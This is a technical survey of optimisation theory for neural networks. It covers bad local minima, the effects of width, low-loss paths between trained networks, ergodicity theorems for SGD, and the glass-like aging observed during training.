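Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found bad local minima in a setting that looks favourable. The target network sums the outputs of k ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one. A second network of the same form, with n neurons, is trained to match it on Gaussian inputs. The loss is the expected squared error over the whole input distribution, which is equivalent to having unlimited data, and it can reach zero whenever n is at least k.

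Their proof starts from an experiment. They ran gradient descent until it stopped at a positive loss, with a gradient of size at most ε and every curvature at least λ > 0. If B bounds the third derivative, then moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

For a tiny ε, this is positive at some small t. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so a local minimum must lie inside. A computer checked the bounds with guaranteed precision. For k = n = 6, the stopping point lay within about one ten-millionth of a minimum with a loss of at least 0.025. Safran and Shamir used this method to prove that suboptimal minima exist for every k = n from 6 to 20.

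They then measured how often gradient descent ends in one, using 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes.

| Neurons in the target | Learner has the same number | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | None found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | None found |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | None found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | None found |

With no spare neurons, failures become more common as both networks grow, reaching 94% at k = n = 20, so a larger network is not automatically easier to train. A couple of spare neurons prevented every failure in this range, but the column for one extra neuron suggests that larger targets may need more. The minima where training gets stuck also have fairly low loss, averaging 0.033 at k = n = 20, compared with about 3.4 for the best constant guess.

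Much worse minima also exist. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) considers two-layer ReLU networks and data that a flat boundary can separate. For any number of neurons, the paper constructs a local minimum with loss above 1/2. At least half the examples activate no neuron, so they produce no gradient. The network classifies the rest with enough margin that they produce none either. This is a larger version of the dead unit in the two-weight ReLU network. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (2020), Frye, Simon and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Ding, Li and Sun that suboptimal minima exist for almost all data sets and architectures, including overparameterized ones.

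Extra width therefore does not remove bad minima in general, but it can make SGD less likely to end in one. In an example from the 2017 paper on separable data, SGD very probably ends in a bad local minimum if the network is small enough and in a global minimum if it is large enough.

### Why great width leads to zero training loss

The dead units partly explain this. With random weights drawn symmetrically around zero, a ReLU neuron is inactive on a given example with probability 1/2. The probability that all the neurons in a layer of twenty are inactive on that example is about one in a million.

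A more general argument follows the errors instead of the weights. Let r be the list of errors on the n training examples. For squared loss and very small steps, the errors change as

dr/dt = −Kr,  with Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output on example i with respect to the weights. The loss can stop falling at a positive value only if some combination of errors produces no net change in the weights, which requires K to have a zero eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalue stays above some κ > 0, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2κt) and reaches zero in the limit. In the two-weight network with one example, K is the single number x² + y², which is zero only at the saddle.

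Width keeps K away from zero. Suppose a network has m pairs of weights and outputs Σxᵢyᵢ/√m. Then K is the average of xᵢ² + yᵢ², which is close to 2 if the weights start with variance 1. To change the output by 1, each weight only has to move about 1/(2√m), or 0.005 for 10,000 pairs. Movements this small barely change K, so if K starts well above zero, it stays well above zero until the errors are gone.

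Proofs for ReLU networks follow the same plan. They typically assume random starting weights of a suitable size, small steps, and sufficiently different training inputs. They also require a width that grows as a high power of the number of examples, a degree of overparameterization that Frye and colleagues call unrealistic. The argument relies on every weight staying near its random starting value, but practical networks change substantially as they learn. It also usually does not apply to large language models, because they train on far more text than they can fit exactly, so their training does not end at zero loss.

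*SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) replaces the assumption about width with the assumption that, roughly, the downhill direction along the training path keeps pointing partly towards the final weights. This property guarantees convergence to a global minimum. It held in the paper's experiments when comparing whole passes through the data, and for most of training when comparing single steps. It remains unclear why real paths should have this property.

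### Searches that miss the critical points

One could test the claim that there are no bad local minima by collecting critical points and checking whether any with high loss are minima. Gradient descent is unsuitable for finding saddles because it moves away from them. Dauphin and colleagues therefore used Newton's method, which fits a quadratic to the loss and jumps to the point where the quadratic's gradient is zero. Related methods minimise the length of the gradient.

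Frye and colleagues show how such a search can fail. One of their examples is a loss of two variables, which along the line y = 0 reduces to x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 40. Its slope is x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. But the slope also has a local minimum at x = √2, where it is about 3.3. A method that minimizes the size of the slope can stop there, although a ball would roll past. They call such a point gradient-flat, because the loss has no curvature in the direction of its gradient.

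They ran a Newton-type search 100 times on a small network trained to reproduce 4 × 4-pixel MNIST images. Only 14% of the runs ended at a likely critical point, while 28% ended in a gradient-flat region and the rest in neither. Yet when they plotted loss against the share of downward directions for the most gradient-flat points of each run, they got the same rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues had taken as evidence about critical points. The likely critical points did not follow this curve. They had the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero, and only a few downward directions.

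This weakens the numerical evidence that high-loss critical points are almost always saddles, but it doesn't show that bad minima are common. Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small a gradient they required, so their paper doesn't show which kind of point they found. In a third, overparameterized network, Frye and colleagues did find a bad local minimum. Their networks were tiny, but they expect gradient-flat regions to be more widespread in larger ones, whose Hessians have more eigenvalues near zero.

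### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Another test checks whether hills in the loss separate networks that training has already found. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two arrangements of a molecule. They placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two trained ones. They then moved each intermediate network downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the chain bent around hills instead of sliding into the valleys at its ends. Where the loss between two neighbours was too high, they inserted another network.

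Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts for each of several architectures, including ResNets and DenseNets, two common types of deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks were different, since among the ResNets and DenseNets, any two shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images. Yet training and test loss stayed almost constant along the curved paths between them, and the test error rate rose only slightly. Draxler and colleagues note that *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) independently reported the same result. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many separately trained networks.

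The curve xy = 1 in the two-weight network shows how this is possible even where the straight line crosses a high barrier. Larger networks also seem to have lower barriers. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with three hidden neurons had high barriers that disappeared when the researchers added more neurons. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) estimates barrier heights from how long pairs of noisy runs take to meet, and finds that they are generally lower in large networks.

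A single low-loss path between two trained networks proves that no high barrier separates them. It provides no evidence about bad minima elsewhere, since both networks trained successfully, and it does not show that SGD would ever travel along the path. All these path-finding experiments used image classifiers or other networks of modest size, so they leave open whether transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have the same connected valleys.

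### Zero training loss and bad generalisation

Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to learn to output x₁ from examples in which x₂ is always zero. The training loss doesn't depend on w₂, so SGD brings w₁ to 1 and never changes w₂. A run that starts with w₂ = 10 therefore reaches zero training loss but is wrong by 10x₂ on any new input. Neither more training nor the noise from random batches reduces this error. The final weights depend on the starting point, so ergodicity fails even though the loss has no barriers.

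*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) shows that deep image classifiers have solutions that fit the training data perfectly but generalise poorly. SGD avoids them from ordinary random starts, and different runs tend to generalise about equally well. But the paper constructs starting weights that lead SGD to these solutions. It first trains the network to fit random labels on the training images, so the construction doesn't need the true labels. When SGD then continues training with the correct labels, the network fits them perfectly but performs much worse on test images than one trained from a random start.

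The effect largely disappears when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. In the linear example, this works because weight decay gradually reduces w₂ to zero from any starting point, while the data keep w₁ close to 1.

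## Theorems on ergodicity and the long-run behaviour of SGD

In the linear example, weight decay removes the effect of the starting point because it makes every run converge to the same weights. Noise from random batches might have a similar effect. If it keeps moving the weights, a long enough run could visit every region, and its starting point would no longer affect where it is likely to be. Mathematicians have proved that this happens under certain conditions, but ordinary training often violates them.

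### SGD as a Markov chain

If SGD uses a constant learning rate and draws each batch independently, the next weights depend only on the current weights and the new random batch, so the sequence of weights is a Markov chain. An invariant distribution of this chain is a probability distribution over the weights that stays the same after a step.

The simplest example has one weight x, the loss λx²/2 and gradient noise σξ, where ξ is a Gaussian random number with variance 1. A step is

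x → (1 − ηλ)x + ησξ

Each step shrinks the influence of the starting value by the factor 1 − ηλ and adds new noise. The weight x therefore keeps fluctuating, but its distribution converges to one with variance ησ²/[λ(2 − ηλ)], where the two effects balance. With η = 0.1 and λ = σ = 1, the limiting standard deviation is 0.23, and after 100 steps only 0.003% of the starting value is left.

For other losses, there may be several invariant distributions, or none if the weights drift off to infinity. At least one exists if the weights stay in a bounded region and the update is continuous. It is unique if the noise can move the weights from any region to any other.

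Park and Yun (2025), in *Description of the Training Process of Neural Networks via Ergodic Theorem*, apply a classical theorem about Markov chains to neural networks. They keep the weights bounded by making the loss rise steeply at the edge of a large region, and they assume independent noise with a positive probability density near zero. For any bounded continuous quantity h, such as the loss, the theorem then gives

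(1/N) Σ h(wₙ) → ∫ h(w) μ(dw)

with probability 1, where wₙ are the weights after n steps, the sum runs over N steps, and μ is the invariant distribution. The average loss over one long run would thus approach a number that does not depend on the start.

These assumptions are slightly too weak for that conclusion, as the double well shows. Between 0 and 1, the slope pulls x towards +1, with a maximum strength of 0.385 at x = 0.577. Suppose η = 0.1 and the gradient noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3. Even if every draw pushes left, a run that starts near +1 can't get past 0.577. This noise has a positive density near zero and the weights stay bounded, but runs in the two wells have different long-run averages.

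Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it can always carry SGD across a barrier in the loss. But a finite data set has only finitely many batches, so at any given weights the noise takes finitely many values and therefore has a maximum size and no density. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) note in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* that ergodicity generally requires noise with a density.

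Park and Yun use the theorem to support a training method with "ghost nodes", which are extra output categories that are never the right answer. Early in training, these nodes give the network more directions of descent. Later, the network assigns them almost no probability, and the loss returns to its original form. With two ghost nodes, the test loss first peaked an average of 4.8 passes through the data earlier, over 30 repetitions with 300 MNIST images each. This experiment used full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise, so it did not test the ergodic theorem.

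### Which minima the long-run distribution favours

Azizian and colleagues calculate where SGD spends its time in the long run if the learning rate is small. They give every path through the space of weights a cost, such that the probability of following the path is roughly e^(−cost/η). For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, the cost of a path w(t) is

∫ ‖ẇ + ∇L‖²/(2σ²) dt

where ẇ is the velocity. Rolling downhill costs nothing, because then ẇ = −∇L. To climb back up the same way, a run needs ẇ = +∇L, and the integrand becomes 2‖∇L‖²/σ². This is 2/σ² times the rate at which the loss rises, so a climb of height ΔL costs 2ΔL/σ². No other way up is cheaper.

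If minimum A has a higher loss than minimum B, SGD escapes A more easily than B. In the long run, it therefore spends more time near B, by a factor of about e^(2(L_A − L_B)/(ησ²)). This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, which gives the probabilities of a body's states at a fixed temperature, with ησ²/2 as the temperature. With σ = 1 and a difference in loss of 0.1, the factor is about 7 at η = 0.1 and about 500 million at η = 0.01. These figures are rough because the formula is accurate only to leading order for small η.

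The favoured minimum need not have the lowest loss if the noise differs from place to place. Azizian and colleagues cite experiments in which the variance of the gradient noise grew in proportion to the loss. Suppose that near a minimum with curvature λ, the variance is σ²λL. In one dimension, the cost of climbing from loss L₀ to loss L₁ is then

2 ln(L₁/L₀)/(σ²λ)

The barrier to escaping a minimum now depends only logarithmically on its depth, while halving the curvature doubles the barrier. A run can therefore spend more time in a flat minimum than in a deeper but sharper one.

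The theorems behind these results assume some noise in every direction at every point. Batch noise cannot satisfy this assumption in a network with more weights than training examples, because it comes from the differences between the gradients of the N examples and their mean, which span at most N − 1 directions. A classifier with a million weights and 50,000 training images has no noise in at least 950,001 directions at any given moment. These directions change as the weights change, so the noise may still reach every region eventually, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

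They also assume a constant learning rate, whereas practitioners usually lower it towards zero by the end of training. According to Azizian and colleagues, SGD then stops being ergodic, and the distribution of its final weights depends crucially on the initial weights.

### How long a run needs to forget its start

Even with ideal noise, a run must cross between minima many times before its averages settle. Ignoring the factor for curvature, Kramers's formula gives a mean wait of about e^(ΔL/T)/η steps to cross a loss barrier of height ΔL, where T = ησ²/2 is the temperature. Averaging the gradients of B independently drawn examples divides σ² by B, so the temperature is proportional to η/B.

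The mean wait to cross a barrier is about 22,000 time units if the barrier is 10 times the temperature, and about 5 × 10⁸ if it is 20 times. Doubling the batch size turns the first case into the second. At η = 0.01, a run of a million steps lasts 10,000 units. Its chance of crossing is 36% in the first case and about 1 in 50,000 in the second, although the ergodic theorem applies equally to both.

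Most landscapes have more than two minima. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, prove that the mean number of steps until SGD gets close to a global minimum lies between

e^((E − ε)/η)  and  e^((E + ε)/η)

for any margin ε > 0, once the learning rate is small enough. The number E depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point.

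They tested this on a loss of two variables with three minima in a row. Runs started near the middle minimum, with the global minimum on one side and a trap on the other. The trap was deeper than the middle minimum, so runs that fell into it took much longer to escape. In this example, E is 2ΔL/σ², where ΔL is the climb from the bottom of the trap to the pass in front of the global minimum. The trap determines the mean time to reach the global minimum even though it does not lie between that minimum and the start. In 500 runs at each learning rate, the mean time grew exponentially with 1/η at close to the predicted rate. The times also formed two clusters, which roughly matched the direct route and the detour through the trap.

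If a landscape has only global minima, E is zero and the mean time grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η. Azizian and colleagues cite proofs that, under some conditions, a network has no bad minima or "bad valleys" if one hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. But a network this wide can usually fit every example, and the gradient noise then disappears at the global minima. This violates the assumption that there is noise everywhere, and Azizian and colleagues leave this case to future work.

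### When the noise dies out

The logarithmic barrier to leaving a minimum, 2 ln(L₁/L₀)/(σ²λ), grows without limit as L₀ approaches zero, which suggests that SGD will not leave a minimum where there is no noise. Azizian and colleagues report a proof by Wojtowytsch that if there is enough noise everywhere else, SGD almost surely reaches the neighbourhood of a global minimum, stays there and converges.

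Wherever the noise and the gradient both vanish, a point mass is an invariant distribution. For the two-weight network trained on one example, this happens at every point on the curve xy = 1. The long-run average of x is 2 for a run that ends at (2, 0.5) and 1 for a run that ends at (1, 1). This failure of ergodicity is harmless because both networks compute the same function. But in the linear example, where x₂ is always zero in the training data, different starting values of w₂ lead to different predictions on new inputs with nonzero x₂.

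### How much linear regression remembers

In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) calculate how much the trained weights of a linear regression depend on their initial values. The model has d weights and is trained on N examples without weight decay. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the target outputs follow a fixed linear rule plus noise. The ratio α = d/N is the number of weights per example.

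The main result follows from the update rule. The gradient on one example is its error multiplied by its input vector, so each step moves the weights along a combination of the N input vectors, whatever the batch. If d is larger than N, these vectors span at most N of the d dimensions, and the part of the weights perpendicular to all of them never changes.

Now change the starting weights slightly and train this copy on the same batches. The difference between the two runs has one part along the input vectors, which training shrinks to zero, and one part at right angles to them, which stays for ever. Because the inputs are random, they favour no direction. On average, the surviving share of the squared length of the perturbation is therefore

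(d − N)/d = (α − 1)/α

This is half at α = 2 and nine tenths at α = 10.

Take two weights and one example with the input (0.6, 0.8). If we raise the first weight by 1, training removes the part of this change that lies along the input, (0.36, 0.48), and leaves (0.64, −0.48), so the first weight ends up 0.64 higher than it would have been. If we raise the second weight by 1 instead, that weight ends up 0.36 higher. The average is 0.5, which matches the formula for α = 2.

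Li and Goldenfeld obtain the same fraction with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting weights with one typical weight in an averaged environment. The theory also predicts how the training and test errors change over time, and these predictions matched their simulations with 1,000 examples. Below α = 1, the data constrain every direction and the perturbation fades completely, so ergodicity breaks at α = 1.

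They argue that broken ergodicity is what allows a model with more weights than examples to generalise, because it keeps the weights close to their start and limits how much they fit the noise in the data. Their formula for the final test error above α = 1 supports this only in part:

(s + r)(α − 1)/α + vα/(α − 1)

Here s is the variance of the starting weights, r is the mean square of the true weights and v is the variance of the output noise. As α rises from 1.1 to 10, the second term falls from 11v to 1.1v, which is the benefit they describe. But the first term grows, and it is larger when s is larger. Training doesn't change the weights in the untouched directions, which protects the model from noise, but the random starting values that remain there only add error.

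Weight decay erases this memory, but it can take a long time. If the learning rate is 0.1 and weight decay has strength 0.0001, each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000. A perturbation in an untouched direction takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

The fraction (α − 1)/α applies only to linear models. In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input vector, and this gradient changes as the network learns. A direction in which no example moves the weights at the first step may matter a thousand steps later. The numbers of weights and examples are therefore not enough to calculate how much a network remembers. The linear argument holds approximately for networks so wide that their gradients hardly change during training. Li and Goldenfeld think a transition of this kind is likely across architectures, but their calculations and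 simulations cover only linear regression.

### Weights that keep moving after the loss settles

In large practical networks, the noise often persists after the loss has stopped falling. Zhang, Li, Sra and Jadbabaie reported this in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2022), which Park and Yun build on. Zhang et al. trained large models, including an image classifier on ImageNet and a transformer on text. The training loss levelled off, but the weights did not converge to a point where the gradient is zero. Their explanation is that the distribution of the weights becomes approximately invariant, so the average loss stays steady while the weights keep moving.

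A steady loss is only weak evidence of ergodicity. With weak noise, runs in the two halves of the double well have the same steady loss, although neither run crosses into the other half.

In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks* (2018), Chaudhari and Soatto show that the most likely paths of SGD resemble closed loops rather than just random jitter around a minimum. They trace this to batch noise that is much stronger in some directions than in others, and that was present in as few as 1% of all directions in their networks. A physical system in equilibrium travels any route equally often both ways, so persistent circulation means that training is out of equilibrium, even if the distribution of the weights is steady. A steady distribution would, however, rule out aging, in which the motion slows as training continues.

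Chaudhari and Soatto also prove that SGD of this kind minimises an average of a function that is generally not the training loss. Their result and the work of Azizian and colleagues on noise that varies from place to place both imply that the loss alone does not determine where SGD spends its time.

### Does SGD sample from a Bayesian posterior?

If the noise were Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, the long-run probability of the weights w would be proportional to e^(−L(w)/T). In Bayesian statistics, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Many losses are the negative logarithm of a likelihood. For these, e^(−L(w)/T) is the likelihood raised to the power 1/T, and SGD would sample from a "tempered" posterior.

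An informal post, *My impression of singular learning theory*, uses this idea to explain why networks generalise. If two functions have the same loss, SGD is more likely to find the one that more weight settings produce, and the post argues that this tends to be the simpler function. The post presents the distribution e^(−L/T) as a basic fact about Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise.

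That fact does not transfer easily to SGD. Azizian and colleagues (2024) explain that existing proofs for Langevin dynamics give no useful bound at a temperature proportional to the learning rate, because convergence then takes exponentially long and the error from taking finite steps becomes uncontrollable. The uneven and vanishing noise of real batches is another obstacle.

An example from the discussion below the post shows that SGD can end far from where the posterior concentrates. A network with two weights outputs θ₁θ₂x and is trained to output zero, with the loss θ₁²θ₂², which is zero on both axes. With enough data, the posterior concentrates near the origin, where the axes cross and the loss is low in every direction. Singular learning theory studies such crossings, but one commenter doubts that anything draws SGD towards them, and a short calculation supports the doubt. With very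 small steps, gradient descent keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant, so a run from (2, 1) stops at (1.73, 0), where the gradient is zero on every example.

Mingard and colleagues tested the Bayesian claim in a different way in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). They trained many networks from random starting weights until they fitted the training data, and recorded how often training produced each function. They compared these frequencies with the estimated probability of getting the same function from random weights that fit the training data. The two were strongly correlated, with smaller differences that depended on training settings such as batch size.

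This result concerns a collection of runs, so it does not require any single run to be ergodic. Suppose x₂ is always zero, as in the linear example, and we train the model many times, drawing the initial w₂ from its prior each time. The data contain no information about w₂, so its posterior is the same as its prior. The final values of w₂ across runs follow this posterior exactly, even though w₂ never changes during a run.

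## Methods from the physics of glasses applied to training

Ergodic theorems describe infinitely long runs, but a glass does not reach equilibrium in any practical amount of time. Physicists who study glasses have therefore developed ways to measure how a system moves before it reaches equilibrium. Applied to training, these methods require little more than the weights saved at different times, so they also work on networks too complicated for the theorems.

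### Glasses, quenches and the p-spin model

A glass is a material that has no obvious order and takes extremely long, perhaps forever, to reach equilibrium. Its motion slows as it gets older, which physicists call aging. *After equilibration* (2026) explains aging with Bouchaud's trap model. A system sits in a trap of depth E for an average time τ₀e^(E/T), where T is the temperature, then jumps out and falls into another trap at random. The density of traps falls with depth as e^(−E/T_g). Deep traps are therefore rare, but they hold the system for so long that below the temperature T_g the average waiting time is infinite. At T = T_g/2, one trap in a hundred holds the system for more than 10,000τ₀, and the system's whole history lasts on average only about twice as long as its longest single stay. An older system is likely to be in a deeper trap.

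Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Comparing Dynamics* that training resembles a quench, a sudden drop from a high temperature to a low one. The initial weights are random, like the arrangement of atoms in a very hot material, and carry no information about the data. Training then moves the weights downhill on the loss with limited noise. The data set corresponds to the fixed, random interactions between the atoms.

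They compare training with the p-spin model, the spherical spin glass that Choromanska and colleagues derived from a simplified network with p layers of weights. The model's energy is a sum of products of p variables, called spins, with each product multiplied by a fixed random number.

*On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (Folena and Zamponi, 2023) summarises what happens to a very large p-spin system after a quench. Its energy falls towards a threshold, above which typical critical points are saddles and below which they are minima. The system ages for ever without getting below the threshold. Its motion slows down near the threshold because it follows directions with almost no curvature. So even in this standard model of a glass, aging after a quench does not come from climbing over barriers, which matter only for reaching energies below the threshold.

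### The displacement between two times

The main instrument is the mean-square displacement of the M weights between a waiting time t_w and a later time t_w + t:

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σ [wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w)]²

Plotting Δ against t for several waiting times shows whether the system ages. The curves coincide if the motion is stationary, but in an aging system the curves for later waiting times lie further to the right, because the weights take longer to move the same distance. A flat stretch in the middle of a curve suggests that the weights are confined to a small region for a while before leaving it. Physicists call this caging when it happens to particles in a glass.

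Aging curves alone do not prove that a landscape is rough, because a single smooth bowl can produce them. Suppose the bowl has many dimensions, with curvatures spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a run starts at distance 1 from the bottom in each direction. With tiny steps and no noise, the distance along a direction of curvature c shrinks as e^(−ct). By time t_w, the motion along the steep directions is over, and only directions with curvature below about 1/t_w still contribute. For large t_w the displacement is

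Δ = (1/t_w) [1/2 − 2/(2 + s) + 1/(2 + 2s)],  with s = t/t_w

It reaches half its final value at t = 3.6t_w. That takes 3,600 units of time if we start measuring at 1,000, and 36,000 if we start at 10,000. If the smallest curvature c is positive, the aging ends at a time of about 1/c.

Bonnaire and colleagues exactly solve a related case, the p-spin model with p = 2. Its only minima are the two global ones, but the energy per spin still approaches its limit slowly, as 3/(8t), because the curvatures at these minima extend down to zero.

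### Three regimes in image classifiers

Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured Δ in four networks: one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons, a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights, a small convolutional network with about 60,000, and a ResNet with about 20 million. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and kept the learning rate constant. Most runs continued long after the network had classified every training image correctly.

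Training went through three regimes. At first the loss hardly changed, and the curves of displacement Δ for different waiting times coincided. Then the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the curves shifted to the right as the waiting time increased, which is aging. Aging stopped once the loss was close to zero. Stronger gradient noise alone makes weights move further, so the late curves were compared after dividing Δ by the noise strength at the waiting time. The rescaled curves roughly coincided, and for moderate t they grew in proportion to t, as in ordinary diffusion. The ResNet runs were too short to show this last regime clearly.

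Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowing to a growing number of flat directions rather than to barriers. The training loss reached almost zero, whereas a p-spin system with as many variables would need an exponentially long time to reach the bottom of its landscape. The displacement curves had no flat stretch in the middle. The network with 10,000 hidden neurons also aged, although earlier theory suggests that networks of this type have no barriers if they are wide enough. These results don't measure barriers directly, but they agree with the low-loss paths that Draxler and colleagues found between trained networks. A recent review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), also describes the landscape as connected wide valleys rather than separate basins.

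The result changed when Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut the hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10 and trained the network on CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off well above zero. The displacement curves coincided at short times, flattened, and then rose, with the rise coming later for longer waiting times, as in a p-spin glass. They conjecture that there are two phases, an easy one for overparameterized networks and a hard, glassy one for networks with too few weights. They could not locate the transition because they tested only one small network and none of intermediate size.

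### Tests with noise of constant strength

SGD noise changes during training, which complicates any comparison with a material at a fixed temperature. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025) therefore trained networks with SGD first, then switched to gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of constant strength. The networks had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, and learned to tell even from odd digits in the 60,000 training images of MNIST. They trained about ten thousand networks, many for over a hundred hours on a processor.

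Without weight decay, the final loss dropped from about 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹⁰ once a network had roughly 11,000 weights, although larger networks did not always reach the low value. With strong weight decay, the landscape had a single minimum, where all weights were zero. With weaker weight decay, networks with different initial weights ended with different final weights and different losses.

They then measured how long it took for a tenth of the weights to move more than a small fixed distance. In the overparameterized networks, this time was inversely proportional to the temperature, as expected if noise moves the weights across a flat region. It did not depend on the waiting time, so there was no aging. In small networks and in networks with weak weight decay, cooling below a certain temperature had no further effect on how fast the weights moved, and the networks aged there.

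Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the cold networks are trapped in basins. The aging they measured is more likely to be slow descent within a basin than escape from one, because the weights still moved at zero temperature, where they could hardly have crossed barriers without noise. The weight-decay result also needs care, because the networks in that test had the same 30 neurons per layer as the underparameterized ones and were too small to fit the data even without weight decay.

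The networks lacked several signs of a true glass. Their relaxation times did not diverge at any temperature above zero, and Kerr Winter and Janssen call such a divergence the defining characteristic of a glass. They also found no caging in any phase. They suggest that the basins of a network have no typical size, unlike the cage that neighbouring particles form around an atom. Unexpectedly, the weights did split into a mobile and an immobile group at low temperatures, as particles in a glass do. This happened in all three kinds of network on MNIST, but not in the overparameterized ones on CIFAR-10.

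Kerr Winter and Janssen's overparameterized networks showed no aging, while those of Baity-Jesi and colleagues aged for a time. The difference probably arose because Kerr Winter and Janssen began measuring after SGD had brought the loss close to zero, when the aging in the earlier experiments had ended.

### Recurrent networks near the threshold

Hertz and Tyrcha (2025), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, studied networks close to the minimum size needed to fit their data. The networks were recurrent, meaning that neurons also receive signals from the previous time step, and learned to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales. As the width w fell towards a critical value w_c, the time to reach a given low loss grew roughly as 1/(w − w_c). Physicists call such a slowdown near a transition critical slowing down.

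To measure aging, they tracked displacement in two-layer networks with 30, 68 and 90 neurons per layer, correcting each increase for the current strength of the noise. The first network was too narrow to finish learning, the second was near the critical width, and the third was wide enough. In the narrow network, the curves for different waiting times t_w nearly coincided when plotted against t/t_w, as in several spin-glass models. In the wide network, the curves nearly coincided only until the loss came close to its final value. Aging therefore accompanied learning in both networks, but stopped in the wide one.

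Each aging curve comes from a single run with one set of starting weights, because the runs took up to 3.2 million steps before the last measurement began. Hertz and Tyrcha repeated one narrow run to check how the loss decayed and found the same exponent, but they did not repeat the aging measurements. They have more evidence for the critical widths and the slowdown, because many separate runs fall on smooth curves and a second set of chorales gave a similar result. They also say that Kerr Winter and Janssen found caging, which Kerr Winter and Janssen explicitly deny.

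Critical slowing down, like aging, can occur without barriers. In a linear regression with random inputs and α weights per training example, the smallest nonzero curvature is (1 − √α)². The slowest direction relaxes in about 12 units of time at α = 0.5, 380 at 0.9 and 40,000 at 0.99, although the landscape is a bowl in all three cases. Li and Goldenfeld find the same kind of slowdown around α = 1. The similarity between recurrent networks and spin glasses near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of a rough landscape. The high final loss of narrow networks is stronger evidence that something blocks them, although part of that loss may simply be the lowest that so few weights allow.

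Some newer work compares copies of a run instead of one run at two times. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) examines grokking, in which a network generalises only long after it has fitted its training data. Copies that branched off at the start soon diverged, then stayed at a constant level of similarity for a while before diverging further. Copies that branched off after 100 or 1,000 steps remained almost identical for much longer. The paper interprets this as glass-like aging. The two-stage separation is better evidence for that interpretation than the stability of the later copies, which would also occur in a simple bowl-shaped loss landscape because the network moves little late in the run.

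Theory has not yet settled whether nonlinear networks age. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) allows for aging by assuming that the motion splits into a fast, stationary part and a slow part that depends on age. This assumption simplifies the equations but does not prove that such networks age.

### Diffusion after the loss has settled

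In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five standard image classifiers already trained on ImageNet. Over ten more passes through the data, the length of each step stayed nearly constant, but the networks kept moving away from their starting weights. The squared distance grew as kᶜ, where k is the number of steps. Ordinary diffusion has c = 1, and physicists call diffusion with any other exponent anomalous.

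Kunin and colleagues attribute the anomalous exponent to many oscillations of the weights that are out of step with one another, without invoking traps or barriers. Training with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, behaves like a particle with mass η(1 + β)/2 and friction 1 − β. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the weights oscillate along every direction whose curvature exceeds about 0.026. Without momentum, they would overshoot only where the curvature exceeded 10.

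An older explanation is that the landscape is rough at many scales, like a coastline. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) compared the losses at pairs of points along SGD runs. On a smooth slope, the mean-square difference in loss grows as the square of the distance between the points, while on a fractal surface it grows as a smaller power. The paper found fractal-like structure early in training and flatter regions later. Because the points came from SGD runs, the results cover only the parts of the landscape that SGD visited. Ly and Gong have since proposed that a multifractal landscape, whose roughness varies from place to place, explains a wide range of training behaviour. They cite that work in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025).

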